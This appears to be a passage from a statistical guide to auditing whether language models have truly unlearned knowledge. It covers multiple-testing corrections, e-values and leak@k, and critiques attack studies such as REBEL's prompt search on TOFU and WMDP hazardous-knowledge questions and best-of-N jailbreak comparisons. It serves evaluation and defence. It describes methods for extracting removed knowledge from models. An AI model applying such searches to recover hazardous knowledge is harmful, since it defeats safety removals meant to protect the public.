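The objection is right about the consequences, and an auditor can choose a limit above 5%. But dropping the correction is a bad way to accept more false alarms, because the number of tests then determines the rate, such as the 34% calculated earlier for eight independent attacks. That rate doesn't depend on how dangerous the knowledge is, and a developer could fairly complain that the standard gets stricter whenever the auditor adds another attack.

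The auditor can instead keep the correction and raise the stated error level, for example to 20%. Holm's thresholds then start at 0.025, and the same six attacks pass as would at 5% without a correction. But with the correction, the chance of even one false alarm has a known limit of 20%, which holds even if the auditor adds attacks to the plan. The chance of detecting a ten-point leak with 200 questions rises from 70% to about 87%.

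Drug regulation is a partial precedent. Under FDA guidance, safety outcomes are subject to the same multiplicity considerations as benefits if a company assesses them with hypothesis tests. The guidance doesn't cover safety analyses outside the planned set of tests, so it doesn't require a worrying side effect to pass a corrected threshold before anyone investigates it.

An audit could separate investigation from punishment in the same way. A finding at the 20% level would pause the release, and the auditor would repeat the successful attacks on 200 fresh questions with a total error rate of 5%. A perfect model would be delayed at most 20% of the time and penalised at most 1% of the time (20% × 5%). If a single attack leaked ten points and was the only one to go through to the second round, the two rounds together would catch it about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a single round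 at 5%.

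## Limiting the share of false findings, and adding attacks during the audit

A developer whose model has failed an audit needs to know what still leaks. If the forget set holds hundreds of facts, a list of 60 leaks is useful even if two or three are false alarms, since these only waste some repair work. A correction that makes even one false alarm unlikely would leave many real leaks off the list.

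*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no findings. One of its examples is screening chemicals for possible drugs. Researchers want as many candidates as possible, but too many false leads would burden the next round of tests.

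### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The procedure, BH for short, works through the p-values from the largest down. With eight tests and a 5% limit, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the largest with 0.05 × 8/8, the next largest with 0.05 × 7/8, and so on down to 0.05 × 1/8 for the smallest.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is at or below its threshold. Count it and all smaller ones as findings.

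| Attack | p-value | BH threshold | BH-adjusted p-value | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training A | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.008 | 0.0023 |
| Optimised prompt A | 0.0068 | 0.0125 | 0.026 | 0.0046 |
| Further training B | 0.012 | 0.01875 | 0.026 | 0.0069 |
| Repeated sampling A | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.0092 |
| Rephrasing A | 0.030 | 0.03125 | 0.048 | 0.0115 |
| Optimised prompt B | 0.045 | 0.0375 | 0.06 | 0.0138 |
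| Repeated sampling B | 0.21 | 0.04375 | 0.24 | 0.0161 |
| Rephrasing B | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.0184 |

The three largest p-values miss their thresholds. Rephrasing A passes, so BH reports five leaks where Holm's procedure reported two.

The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of findings that are false. If the auditor counts every p-value up to some cutoff as a finding, eight useless attacks would produce 8 × cutoff false findings on average. At a cutoff of 0.03125, that is 0.25 false findings, or 5% of the five findings. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure picks the cutoff that gives the most findings while keeping this estimated share at or below 5%.

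The advantage over Holm grows with the number of tests. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the auditor invents 200 authors and gives each one's father a random job from a list of 50. After an attack, the auditor ranks the 50 jobs for each author by the probability the model gives them. Guessing puts the right job first 2% of the time, so no author can have a p-value below 0.02. Holm's first threshold is 0.05/200 = 0.00025, so Holm would find no leaks even if the model ranked the right job first for all 200 authors.

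BH reports every first-place job if there are at least 80 of them, because 0.05 × 80/200 = 0.02, but none if there are only 79. Of the 80, about 78 would be real leaks and two or three would be lucky guesses. An auditor who expects fewer leaks needs facts that are harder to guess, such as random four-digit codes, for which a first place has a p-value of 0.0001.

### Why a verdict needs a different limit

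If the removal was perfect, every finding is false. The false share is then 100% when the audit finds anything and zero when it doesn't, so its average equals the chance of at least one false finding. The false discovery rate is therefore the same as the family-wise error rate, and an audit using BH would fail a perfect model at most 5% of the time.

The chance of any false finding and the false discovery rate differ once some leaks are real. Suppose four of eight independent attacks obviously work and the other four recover nothing. With Holm, the chance of wrongly counting any of the useless attacks as a success is at most 5%. With BH, it is about 12%, but the false discovery rate is only 2.5%, because there is usually no false finding and a single one would be only one of five. If 100 of 200 facts leak, BH's list would contain at least one false leak more than 90% of the time.

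So BH can support the statement that something leaks, but it is a poor basis for verdicts that depend on a particular leak. For example, a regulator might fail a model if BH's list of leaks includes any of ten dangerous facts. If the model has lost all ten but leaks 100 harmless ones, BH will test the dangerous facts at a threshold of about 0.026 and wrongly fail the model about 23% of the time. An auditor who wanted the model to fail could make this more likely by adding facts that were sure to leak.

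Benjamini and Hochberg's medical example has this weakness. A trial compared two treatments for heart attacks on 15 outcomes, and the p-value for deaths was 0.0095. The Bonferroni threshold was 0.0033, so only the reductions in allergic reactions and two kinds of bleeding were significant. BH raised the threshold to 0.013, which added the reduction in deaths. Benjamini and Hochberg conclude that the claim about deaths has "appropriate confidence". But the threshold rose because the new treatment caused fewer allergic reactions and less bleeding, and a doctor who cares mainly about deaths would want stronger evidence.

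### Tests that depend on one another

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but the eight attacks use the same questions, so their tests may not be independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended the proof to tests with a kind of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a high score on a test whose null hypothesis is true must never make high scores on the other tests less likely.

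Their cases include comparing many treatments with a single control group. The hypothetical audit is similar, because a control that happens to do badly makes all eight attacks look stronger, so BH is probably safe there. It might not be if recovering one fact makes recovering another less likely. For instance, if an attack asks the model to list phone numbers in an answer of limited length, each number the model writes leaves less room for others.

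An auditor who can assume nothing about the dependence between the tests can use the **Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure**, which divides the error level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is 2.72 for eight tests and 5.88 for 200. In the worst case, ordinary BH at 5% could have a false discovery rate of 13.6% with eight tests and 29% with 200, though Benjamini and Yekutieli call that case "quite bizarre" and rare in practice.

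On the eight p-values, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure yields one finding, further training A. Holm yields two, also works under any dependence, and gives a stronger guarantee. Holm is therefore the better choice for an auditor who has a short list and doubts the dependence condition. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure becomes useful for long lists with many leaks. For the 60th finding among 200 facts, its threshold is about seven times Holm's.

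*Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) gives a version of Benjamini-Yekutieli that never reports fewer findings than the original and sometimes reports more. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) does the same for BH, without needing a stronger dependence condition. On one dataset with 4,919 tests, Goeman's method raised the number of findings from 1,340 to 1,412. It made no difference at the 5% level on the 15 outcomes of the heart attack trial, so it matters mainly for long lists of tests.

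### How strong results help weak ones

Choosing the family of tests takes more care with BH than with Holm, because adding tests can make the others easier to pass. Suppose the auditor adds 16 tests to the original eight. If all 16 give tiny p-values, six of the original eight attacks count as successful, including optimised prompt B, which failed before. If all 16 give p-values close to 1, only one of the original eight counts as successful.

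The reason is in the formula for the adjusted p-value, which is roughly

p-value × number of tests ÷ rank

Adding a test raises the number of tests. If the new test has a smaller p-value than some of the others, it also pushes those tests down the ranking, which lowers their adjusted p-values.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. It looks for signs of hidden knowledge in a model's internal activations by comparing the activations for a question about, say, Harry Potter with those for the same question with the names replaced. The differences point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the books, and in scattered directions if it doesn't.

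The researchers used five methods to make three language models unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. They then tested whether the amount of scatter predicts how well four attacks work. They correlated each attack's success with many measures of scatter at every layer of the model, which gave 4,224 tests.

For an optimised-prompt attack, the strongest correlation was −0.85 (p = 0.0008), from only 11 unlearned models. Its BH-adjusted p-value was 0.057 among the tests for that attack and 0.046 among all 4,224 tests, so it is significant at the 5% level only when the correction covers all 4,224 tests.

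If each attack contributed the same number of tests, pooling multiplied the total by four. The adjusted value could fall only because the rank rose even more, by a factor of about five. Many of the results that moved ahead of it must have come from the other attacks. They likely came from an attack that puts example questions and answers in the prompt, whose best predictor passed both ways, with adjusted values of 0.006 and 0.009. The effect was larger for an attack that manipulates the activations directly. Its best predictor's adjusted value fell from 0.987 to 0.224, which is still far from significant.

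Some of those strong results are probably near-copies of one another, because neighbouring layers tend to behave alike and one measure is an exact transformation of another. One real relationship can therefore take up many places in the ranking and make it easier for unrelated results to pass.

The right value for a claim about that particular attack is 0.057. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that limiting the false discovery rate separately in several large families also limits it overall, provided the families contain some real effects. But limiting the overall rate doesn't limit it in each family, because most of the errors in a pooled list can fall in one family. Peleg and colleagues report both values and call the layer-by-layer search exploratory, but their main text relies on the more lenient correction.

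Both values come from tests of whether scatter predicts an attack's success. A significant result would support using scatter to screen models with little compute, but it would not show that the optimised prompts had recovered any knowledge.

### Stopping early and inventing new attacks

Everything so far assumes that the auditor chose the attacks and the number of questions in advance. This is rarely true in real audits. An auditor may stop once an attack succeeds, or think of a new attack after reading the model's answers.

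Suppose the auditor runs one attack, calculates the p-value after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions, and stops as soon as it is at most 0.05. Each check is another chance for the p-value to reach the threshold by luck, so a perfect removal would fail the audit about 10% of the time instead of 5%. If the auditor could keep adding questions and checking forever, even a perfect removal would be certain to fail eventually.

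Stopping at the first successful attack creates the same problem, and correcting for the number of attacks tried so far doesn't solve it. An auditor who runs up to eight independent attacks, testing the first at 0.05, the second at 0.05/2, the third at 0.05/3 and so on, would wrongly find recovery about 13% of the time. As with repeated audits, the thresholds for all the attacks the auditor might run have to add up to at most 0.05.

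Testing new attacks on old questions creates another problem. Suppose the model guesses well by luck on the 200 questions under one role-play prompt, and the auditor writes a slightly different one because the first looked promising. The new prompt will probably produce many of the same lucky answers. Its p-value is too small because it is calculated as if the auditor had chosen the prompt without seeing those answers. No correction for the number of tests fixes this, so the new attack needs fresh questions.

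### Evidence as winnings

An **e-value** is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value, like a small p-value, is evidence against the null hypothesis. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) lists betting scores among the main examples. For a betting score, the auditor starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true, and the e-value is the number of dollars the auditor has at the end.

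In the multiple-choice audit, the auditor could bet that the true rate is 35% instead of 25%. Each correct answer then multiplies the money by 0.35/0.25 = 1.4, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.75, or about 0.87. If the model only guesses, the average multiplier is

0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.867 = 1

The e-value after 200 questions is the product of all 200 multipliers. For the earlier result of 62 correct answers, it is about 3.

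A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches 20 at most one time in 20, so an e-value of 20 gives the same protection as a p-value of 0.05. The auditor needs 66 correct answers to reach an e-value of 20, compared with 61 for the ordinary test.

In return, the auditor may check the results after every question and stop at any time. Because the bets are fair, no stopping rule can make them profitable on average. But each multiplier must be fair given all earlier answers, so the auditor should bet once on each group of related questions.

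E-values also let the auditor continue a promising investigation. Suppose the 62 correct answers look suspicious, so the auditor writes 200 new questions and the model gets 65 right, giving an e-value of about 13. The auditor can multiply this by the first e-value of 3 to get 39, well above 20. With ordinary p-values, the decision to continue would have distorted the result.

Multiplying e-values is valid only if the second averages at most 1 whatever happened in the first round. Results on the same questions, such as those from three seeds or four metrics, don't meet this condition. The auditor can average their e-values instead, which Wang and Ramdas note is always valid.

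### Benjamini-Hochberg with e-values

Wang and Ramdas adapted BH to e-values. Their **e-BH procedure** sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

number of hypotheses ÷ (k × error level)

The top k hypotheses are the findings. With eight attacks and a 10% limit, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 80. Two findings need 40 each, four need 20 each, and eight need 10 each.

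The e-BH procedure limits the false discovery rate no matter how the tests depend on one another. Suppose it reports R findings at the 10% level. Each false finding adds 1/R to the share of findings that are false. The procedure reports a finding only if its e-value is at least 8/(0.1 × R), so 1/R is at most 0.1/8 times that e-value. The false share is therefore at most 0.1/8 times the sum of the useless attacks' e-values. Each of these e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most eight of them, so the average false share, which is the false discovery rate, is at most 10%. This holds even if the attacks are correlated, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

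The e-BH procedure has lower power than BH. With the bets described above, a lone e-value of 80 requires 69 correct answers out of 200, while BH at 10% requires 65. If the attack truly raises the model's accuracy to 35%, e-BH detects the increase about 59% of the time and BH about 79%.

Turning existing p-values into e-values loses even more statistical power. One valid conversion, 0.5 divided by the square root of the p-value, turns further training A's p-value of 0.001 into an e-value of only 16. With e-values converted this way, e-BH finds none of the eight attacks significant at the 10% level, while ordinary BH finds six. Wang and Ramdas describe a way to "boost" e-values whose distribution under the null hypothesis is known. This would bring e-BH up to four findings, the same number as the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. So an auditor who planned the whole audit in advance and has ordinary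 p-values gains little from e-BH. It is most useful when the auditor calculates e-values directly and wants to choose the next steps during the audit.

### Letting an AI system search for patterns

AI systems can now invent and test hypotheses about other models far faster than a human auditor can. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied how often the findings from such searches are false. They had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of text and image generators. A model might look for dishes whose recipes come out longer in French than in English, or for prompts that produce too many cats of one colour.

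They first tried five search methods that rely on the searching model's own judgment, with no statistical test. They then retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that 40% to 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the method.

The researchers then had each method search with half of the queries and test its findings on the other half, and applied e-BH with a 10% limit. The estimated false discovery rates fell to 2% or less on the text tasks. On the image tasks they averaged between 7% and 19%, possibly because some of the hypotheses weren't properly testable. The methods also found 36% fewer real patterns on average.

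Part of this loss comes from having to set the number of hypotheses beforehand. If the number is set at 100 but the searcher tests only 20, e-BH requires e-values five times as large as it would for 20. Using the actual number isn't safe, because it may depend on luck. A searcher that stops proposing hypotheses after a lucky streak would have a short list, and therefore a low threshold, exactly when its e-values were too high.

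The paper's new method, DISCO, gets around this by limiting what the searcher sees. It works in rounds:

1. The searcher picks a hypothesis, either a new one or one that it has already tested.
2. The target model answers a batch of fresh queries about it.
3. A statistical test turns the answers into a p-value and then an e-value, which multiplies the hypothesis's running total.
4. DISCO "freezes" a hypothesis, so that the searcher can't test it again, once its total reaches 50 or it has had three rounds.
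5. When the queries run out, DISCO applies e-BH with the number of hypotheses the searcher actually tested.

In the main version, the searcher sees only which of three broad ranges each total falls into, not the exact totals or the target's answers. Once those ranges are known, the number of hypotheses gives no further information about how much chance raised any particular total. DISCO can then use the actual number of hypotheses after adjusting the error level for what the ranges reveal and for the small chance that a false hypothesis reaches 50.

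With a 10% limit, DISCO found about seven real patterns per run on both the text and the image tasks. A similar method that fixed the number of hypotheses in advance found a little over four. Hiding the exact totals from the searcher seems to have helped. On the text tasks, the version that showed only ranges found 8.9 real patterns, while a version that showed exact totals, and therefore needed a stricter correction, found 5.3.

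DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or lower, far below the 10% it allows. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH in general tends to stay below its allowed rate, so DISCO could probably make more findings without exceeding 10%.

A simpler method, which controlled the error for each hypothesis separately without correcting for the number of hypotheses, found slightly more real patterns than DISCO on the text tasks (7.9 against 7.1). Its estimated false discovery rate was also about 1%. But in a simulation where real patterns were rare, the simpler method exceeded the limit and DISCO didn't. Most attacks on a well-unlearned model should fail, so real patterns should be rare there too, and the correction matters more in an unlearning audit than the text tasks suggest.

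### Using this in an unlearning audit

Madras and colleagues didn't test unlearned models, and their experiments had no never-trained control, but their basic approach still applies to unlearning audits. An AI attacker could search freely for prompts that seem to bring back the removed knowledge, as long as the forget set is large enough for the auditor to test each candidate prompt on questions not used in the search.

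DISCO also assumes that each answer depends only on the current query. Rephrased prompts meet this condition if every conversation starts fresh. Attacks that train the model further meet it only if each run begins with a new copy of the unlearned model.

A human auditor probably doesn't need DISCO's restrictions. It's simpler to reserve places for more attacks than the auditor expects to run and count the unused ones as e-values of zero. Planning for 20 attacks instead of eight raises the e-value a lone finding needs from 80 to 200, but this takes only 71 correct answers instead of 69. The difference is larger for an AI attacker that might try five prompts or 500. If it tried five, a lone finding would need 78 correct answers with 500 places reserved, but 68 if the auditor could use the actual number.

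For a pass-or-fail verdict, the auditor can apply e-BH at the 5% level and fail the model if there is any finding. This wrongly fails a perfect removal at most 5% of the time, because when no attack works, the expected share of false findings equals the chance of making any finding. With 20 places, a lone finding would need an e-value of 400, or 73 correct answers.

The hardest requirement is knowing the baseline, which is how well a model without the knowledge would do. E-values average at most 1 only if the auditor knows this. Suppose the auditor bets against a rate of 25%, but a never-trained control would really get 32%, as in the earlier example. The bets are slightly favourable, and the winnings compound. A perfectly unlearned model would typically produce an e-value of about 8 after 200 questions and about 30,000 after 1,000. An auditor who is free to continue until the evidence looks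 convincing will therefore always end up concluding that this model still has the knowledge. As with ordinary tests, the remedy is to bet against the highest plausible control score.

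## Reporting the best of many attempts

A corrected test can show that the strongest of many attacks recovers something, but not how much. That attack's score, the obvious figure to publish, is usually too high.

Suppose an auditor tries 20 independent attacks on 40 questions each, and every attack has a true recovery rate of 5%. Each attack gets two answers right on average, but some get more by chance, and the best of the 20 averages 4.9 right answers, or about 12%. If the auditor reruns that best attack on 40 fresh questions, it averages 5%. This seven-point difference is **best-of-N selection bias**, the amount by which the best of N noisy results overstates the true value of the attempt that produced it.

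Taking the best of N attempts can also raise the true success rate. A user who asks for a phone number 20 times needs only one answer that contains it, provided they can recognise the right number, for instance by calling it. The auditor can therefore treat "20 tries, keep the best" as a single attack, as with restarts of further training. But it is a mistake to report the winning attack's observed rate as its true rate. In the example, someone who used the winning attack on other facts would recover 5% of them, not 12%.

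The bias shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 200 questions instead of 40, the best score would average about 8%. The bias also shrinks when one attack is much better than the rest. If one of the 20 attacks had a true recovery rate of 30%, it would nearly always score highest, and the best score would average almost exactly 30%. So the bias is worst when no attack is much better than the others, which is what an auditor should expect after a good removal. In the multiple-choice audit, the best of eight independent attacks on a perfect removal would average about 29%, although every attack's true rate is 25%.

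An auditor who can't collect new data can still report a cautious lower bound. If the model answers 70 of 200 questions correctly under the best of eight attacks, the ordinary 95% lower bound on its accuracy is about 29%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by eight, which lowers the bound to about 27%. The corrected bound is valid even though the auditor picked the attack after seeing the scores.

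Gupta and colleagues avoided the bias by averaging over their eight kinds of prompt. But an average understates what an attacker could do after finding out which prompt works best.

### What a user with k tries can obtain

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) proposes the metric leak@k, which is the expected score of the most revealing of k random answers to the same question. If each answer either leaks the fact or doesn't, leak@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks it.

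The simplest way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and check whether any of them leaks. The researchers instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the c answers that leak, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible batches of k answers that contain at least one leak. (For graded scores, they apply it at every possible cutoff and average the results.)

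Suppose four of 200 answers leak a fact. The formula gives 19% for leak@10, because 19% of all possible batches of ten contain at least one of the four. A single batch of ten would score this question either zero or one. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, but the single batch ignores the other 190 answers, so its score depends on which ten the auditor drew. Averaging over all batches removes this dependence and reduces the variance due to sampling answers to at most k/n times that of a single batch, or 5% here. With k = 128 and the same 200 answers, the guaranteed reduction is much smaller, since the variance could still be 64% of a single batch's.

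The estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the observed leak rate, is too low on average, sometimes by a lot. If one of 200 answers leaks, it gives 47% for leak@128, while the unbiased formula gives 64%.

### The control gives the answers too

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearning methods meant to make a small Llama model forget 20 of the invented authors it had learned about from TOFU. They drew 200 answers to each of 400 questions, sampling each word with the probability the model gave it. A second model checked whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows leak@k for some of the models.

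| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 64 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| Never-trained control | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

The control model was never trained on the 20 authors, yet it "leaked" 62% of the answers in 128 tries. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also found that a model never trained on TOFU's forget set often answered its questions correctly, including some that seemed hard to guess. The paper suggests that the authors the model did learn about resemble the ones it didn't.

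Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail, but their table supports this for only some of them. GradDiff and NPO, which train the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, score above the control. By the formula used earlier for Gupta and colleagues' results, NPO left 47% of the removable knowledge recoverable in 128 tries, and GradDiff left 81%. But BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) and LoUK (another existing method) score below the control at every number of tries in the table. They show no sign of failure in this test, although their scores rise steeply with more tries.

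Even NPO's 12-point lead is less certain than it looks. It is nearly four standard errors if the 400 questions are independent, but there are 20 questions about each author, and a correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same author would reduce it to about two. There is also only one control, and another harmless model might have scored a few points higher.

LoUK's result could change with more tries. Going from 64 to 128 tries raises its score by 12 points and the control's by only 6. If both continued at that pace, LoUK would overtake the control before 256 tries. LoUK may have made the right answers rare without removing them.

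The paper's own method, RULE, has the opposite problem. It repeatedly samples the model's answers to the forget questions and trains the model against the ones that leak. The resulting leak rate is 4% in 128 tries, far below the control. That is a strong defence against these questions, but a model that had never seen the authors would guess correctly much more often. RULE has probably taught the model to avoid the right answers, and the researchers tested it on the same questions they used for training.

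### Other settings and judges

Whether BLUR-NPO scores above or below the control depends on how the models choose each word. When they always choose the most probable next word, BLUR-NPO answers correctly 9.5% of the time and the control 8.3%. With random sampling, a single try succeeds 11.1% of the time for BLUR-NPO and 16.8% for the control. An auditor who compared 128 random tries by the unlearned model with one fixed answer from the control would get 55% against 8% and report a large leak.

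An average over single tries can also hide what happens to individual questions. For one unlearned model, Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions by whether the model's most probable answer leaked. When they switched to random sampling, the leak rate rose from zero to 10.7% on the questions that hadn't leaked and fell from 100% to 62.4% on those that had. The overall average barely moved, but a user with many tries benefits greatly from the change, because a question that leaks 10% of the time will probably leak at least once in ten tries.

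On TOFU, the ratings of a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, largely matched those of the first, and leakage again rose with more tries at high randomness. This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to one judge. Adding a second judge doesn't solve the problem of guessing, because even a perfect judge would count a lucky guess as correct.

The researchers also tested news stories from after August 2023. In their table of exact scores at full randomness, NPO scores 0.94 and BLUR-NPO 0.79 in 128 tries. The table has no row for the control, but their examples show that it could often find the answers too. Within 64 tries, it correctly answered that route 669 would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. Within 128 tries, it also stated how many jobs Vodafone planned to cut.

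Some unlearned models don't leak more with more tries. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% no matter how many answers the researchers sampled. They attribute this to excessive forgetting. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94% of the time.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports a more recent exception to the claim that almost all methods fail. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, 64 samples recovered 0.25% of the answers from a DeepSeek model and none from a Gemma model. These scores are so far below what guessing would achieve that the models are probably withholding answers, which still protects against this attack.

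### A search that sees the hidden answer

Plain sampling repeats the same question. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, instead search for a better question, separately for each fact:

1. A prompt writer, itself a language model, writes 1,500 versions of the question. It sees the hidden answer but has instructions not to reveal it.
2. The unlearned model answers each version, and a judge scores how much of the hidden answer comes out.
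3. If the judge declares a leak, the search stops and the question counts as recovered.
4. Otherwise, the search keeps the 20 best versions, writes 80 variations of each, and continues with smaller numbers for up to five rounds.

That is up to 4,220 prompts per question. Scoring WMDP requires no judge, because a question counts as recovered once the model gives the right option the highest probability. The prompt writer also sees the probabilities of all the options and can argue against the strongest wrong one.

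| Test | Unlearning method | Original question | 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | SimNPO | 2% | 45% | 60% |
| TOFU | NPO | 5% | 19% | 36% |
| TOFU | GradDiff | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| WMDP | IDKNLL | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| WMDP | NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| WMDP | SimNPO | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| WMDP | GradDiff | 21% | 24% | 31% |

The 93% figure is for IDKNLL, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know. Rybak and colleagues conclude that current methods remove knowledge only superficially.

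The paper doesn't report running the search on a never-trained control, even in its appendices. It argues that if a model has truly forgotten something, no attacker using only prompts should be able to recover it reliably. That is true of random phone numbers, but TOFU's control produced 62% of the answers in 128 tries without any clever prompts.

Subtracting that 62% from REBEL's results would be wrong. Rybak and colleagues report a score of 19% for NPO on TOFU after 1,000 samples, while Reisizadeh and colleagues report 74.5% after only 128. The two teams used different judges and may have used different versions of the model. A control is informative only if it goes through the same search, with the same judge, as the model it is compared with.

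Some of the published examples show how the search could succeed without hidden knowledge. In one, the model was supposed to have forgotten that an invented author grew up in Karachi. The prompt that counted as a success asked it to imagine being this author and reflecting on "your childhood in Karachi". (The unlearned model had in fact named Karachi in reply to the original question, but the judge missed it.) Another prompt asked which "universe" an author's "literary magic" enchants, a broad hint at *Star Wars*. One rewritten biology question asked about a different property of the genes than the original question did, but the search still counted the original answer as recovered.

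Auditors can reasonably give the prompt writer the answer when testing whether knowledge remains, provided the control gets the same help. But the result is a poor measure of what an outsider could learn, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't steer the search towards it and may not recognise it among 4,220 replies.

The comparison with plain sampling is also uneven, because REBEL had four times as many tries. For SimNPO on TOFU, going from 500 to 1,000 samples added four points. Two more doublings at that pace would bring plain sampling to about 53%, so much of REBEL's lead may come from its extra tries. For IDKNLL on WMDP, the same doubling added only one point, so REBEL's lead there must come mostly from the rewritten questions.

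Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a more extreme case in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. One paper reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 tries per request and the older attack had only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. In another comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% against one of the safest models tested. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model unmodified requests 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, though a different judge scored the responses.

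### Luck and mistakes over thousands of tries

Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options, and each rewording makes it guess afresh. The chance that it picks the right option at least once in ten tries is

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%

After 4,220 tries, success is practically certain. A real model's answers aren't independent, because similar wordings often produce the same answer. But a search that deliberately varies the wording, and measures which versions raise the right option's probability, could do better than random guessing.

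Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, raise the same concern about TOFU, where many questions need only a yes or a no. They test each fact with 15 rewordings, and again with example questions in front, and count it as forgotten only if every answer is wrong. A model that had forgotten a yes-or-no fact and guessed at random would almost always get at least one answer right, and so fail the test. So they wrote 100 questions about lesser-known historical events whose answers are specific names, dates or places.

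A judge's false alarms also accumulate over many attempts. If a judge wrongly reports a leak in 0.1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 12% in 128 tries, 63% in 1,000 and 98.5% in 4,220. To keep that chance below 5% over all 4,220 tries, the judge could make at most one such error in about 82,000 harmless answers. Confirming an error rate that low would take about 250,000 labelled harmless answers with no false alarms.

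Rybak and colleagues say that their judge's errors mostly make success rates too low, because it may miss subtle leaks. That is plausible for one answer but not for a long search. After a missed leak, the search continues and has thousands more chances to find one, as it did with the author from Karachi, whereas a false alarm ends the search and is counted as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to report the best of many jailbreak attempts. It reports that people checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed that only 1,437 were. One of the attacks sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were truly harmful.

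That correction can be too harsh because it assumes that every success rests on a single flagged answer. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the chance that at least one flagged answer was genuine. False alarms often affected repeated sampling less than a single try, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers. If 30% of flagged answers are genuine, one flagged answer is weak evidence, but ten independent flagged answers would include at least one genuine answer 97% of the time. But ten flagged answers to the same question may all contain the same mistake, so someone should read a few of them.

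### Evidence that REBEL's results aren't all luck

Rybak and colleagues had an expert review a set of their judge's verdicts, and the expert found no false alarms among scores of 0.95 or more. They also gave the judge strict instructions, such as not to count a matching surname as a leak. The judge still made at least one mistake. It counted an invented book title as a leak, although the "hidden knowledge" for that question was that no public information exists about an author's next book.

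The models that resisted the search provide better evidence about the judge's false-alarm rate. On TOFU, the search succeeded on only 8% of questions for GradDiff. If the judge had raised false alarms independently in even 0.1% of answers, nearly every question would have counted as recovered. The rate for this model was probably at most about one in 50,000. But GradDiff sometimes replied with only blank lines, which are easy to judge. The judge would have many more chances to make mistakes on a model that was never trained on the material but writes fluent, plausible biographies.

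On WMDP, SimNPO and GradDiff stayed at 33% and 31% under the same search, so trying thousands of rewordings doesn't always produce a high score. But these two models may have resisted the search for reasons unrelated to what they know. In both published WMDP examples for SimNPO, the model gave option B a probability above 80% and split the rest almost identically, although the questions were unrelated. If a model nearly always chooses the same letter, rewording will do little to change its score, whether or not it has the knowledge. Rewording might raise the score of a healthy control much more easily, because its answers depend on the question. These results therefore show that the search can fail, but not how often it would succeed on a model that had never known the facts.

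One of Rybak and colleagues' findings is valid without a control. NPO and SimNPO had similar scores on standard forgetting tests, but the search succeeded more often against NPO on WMDP and more often against SimNPO on TOFU. An auditor therefore can't use the standard scores to predict how often a search will succeed against a model.

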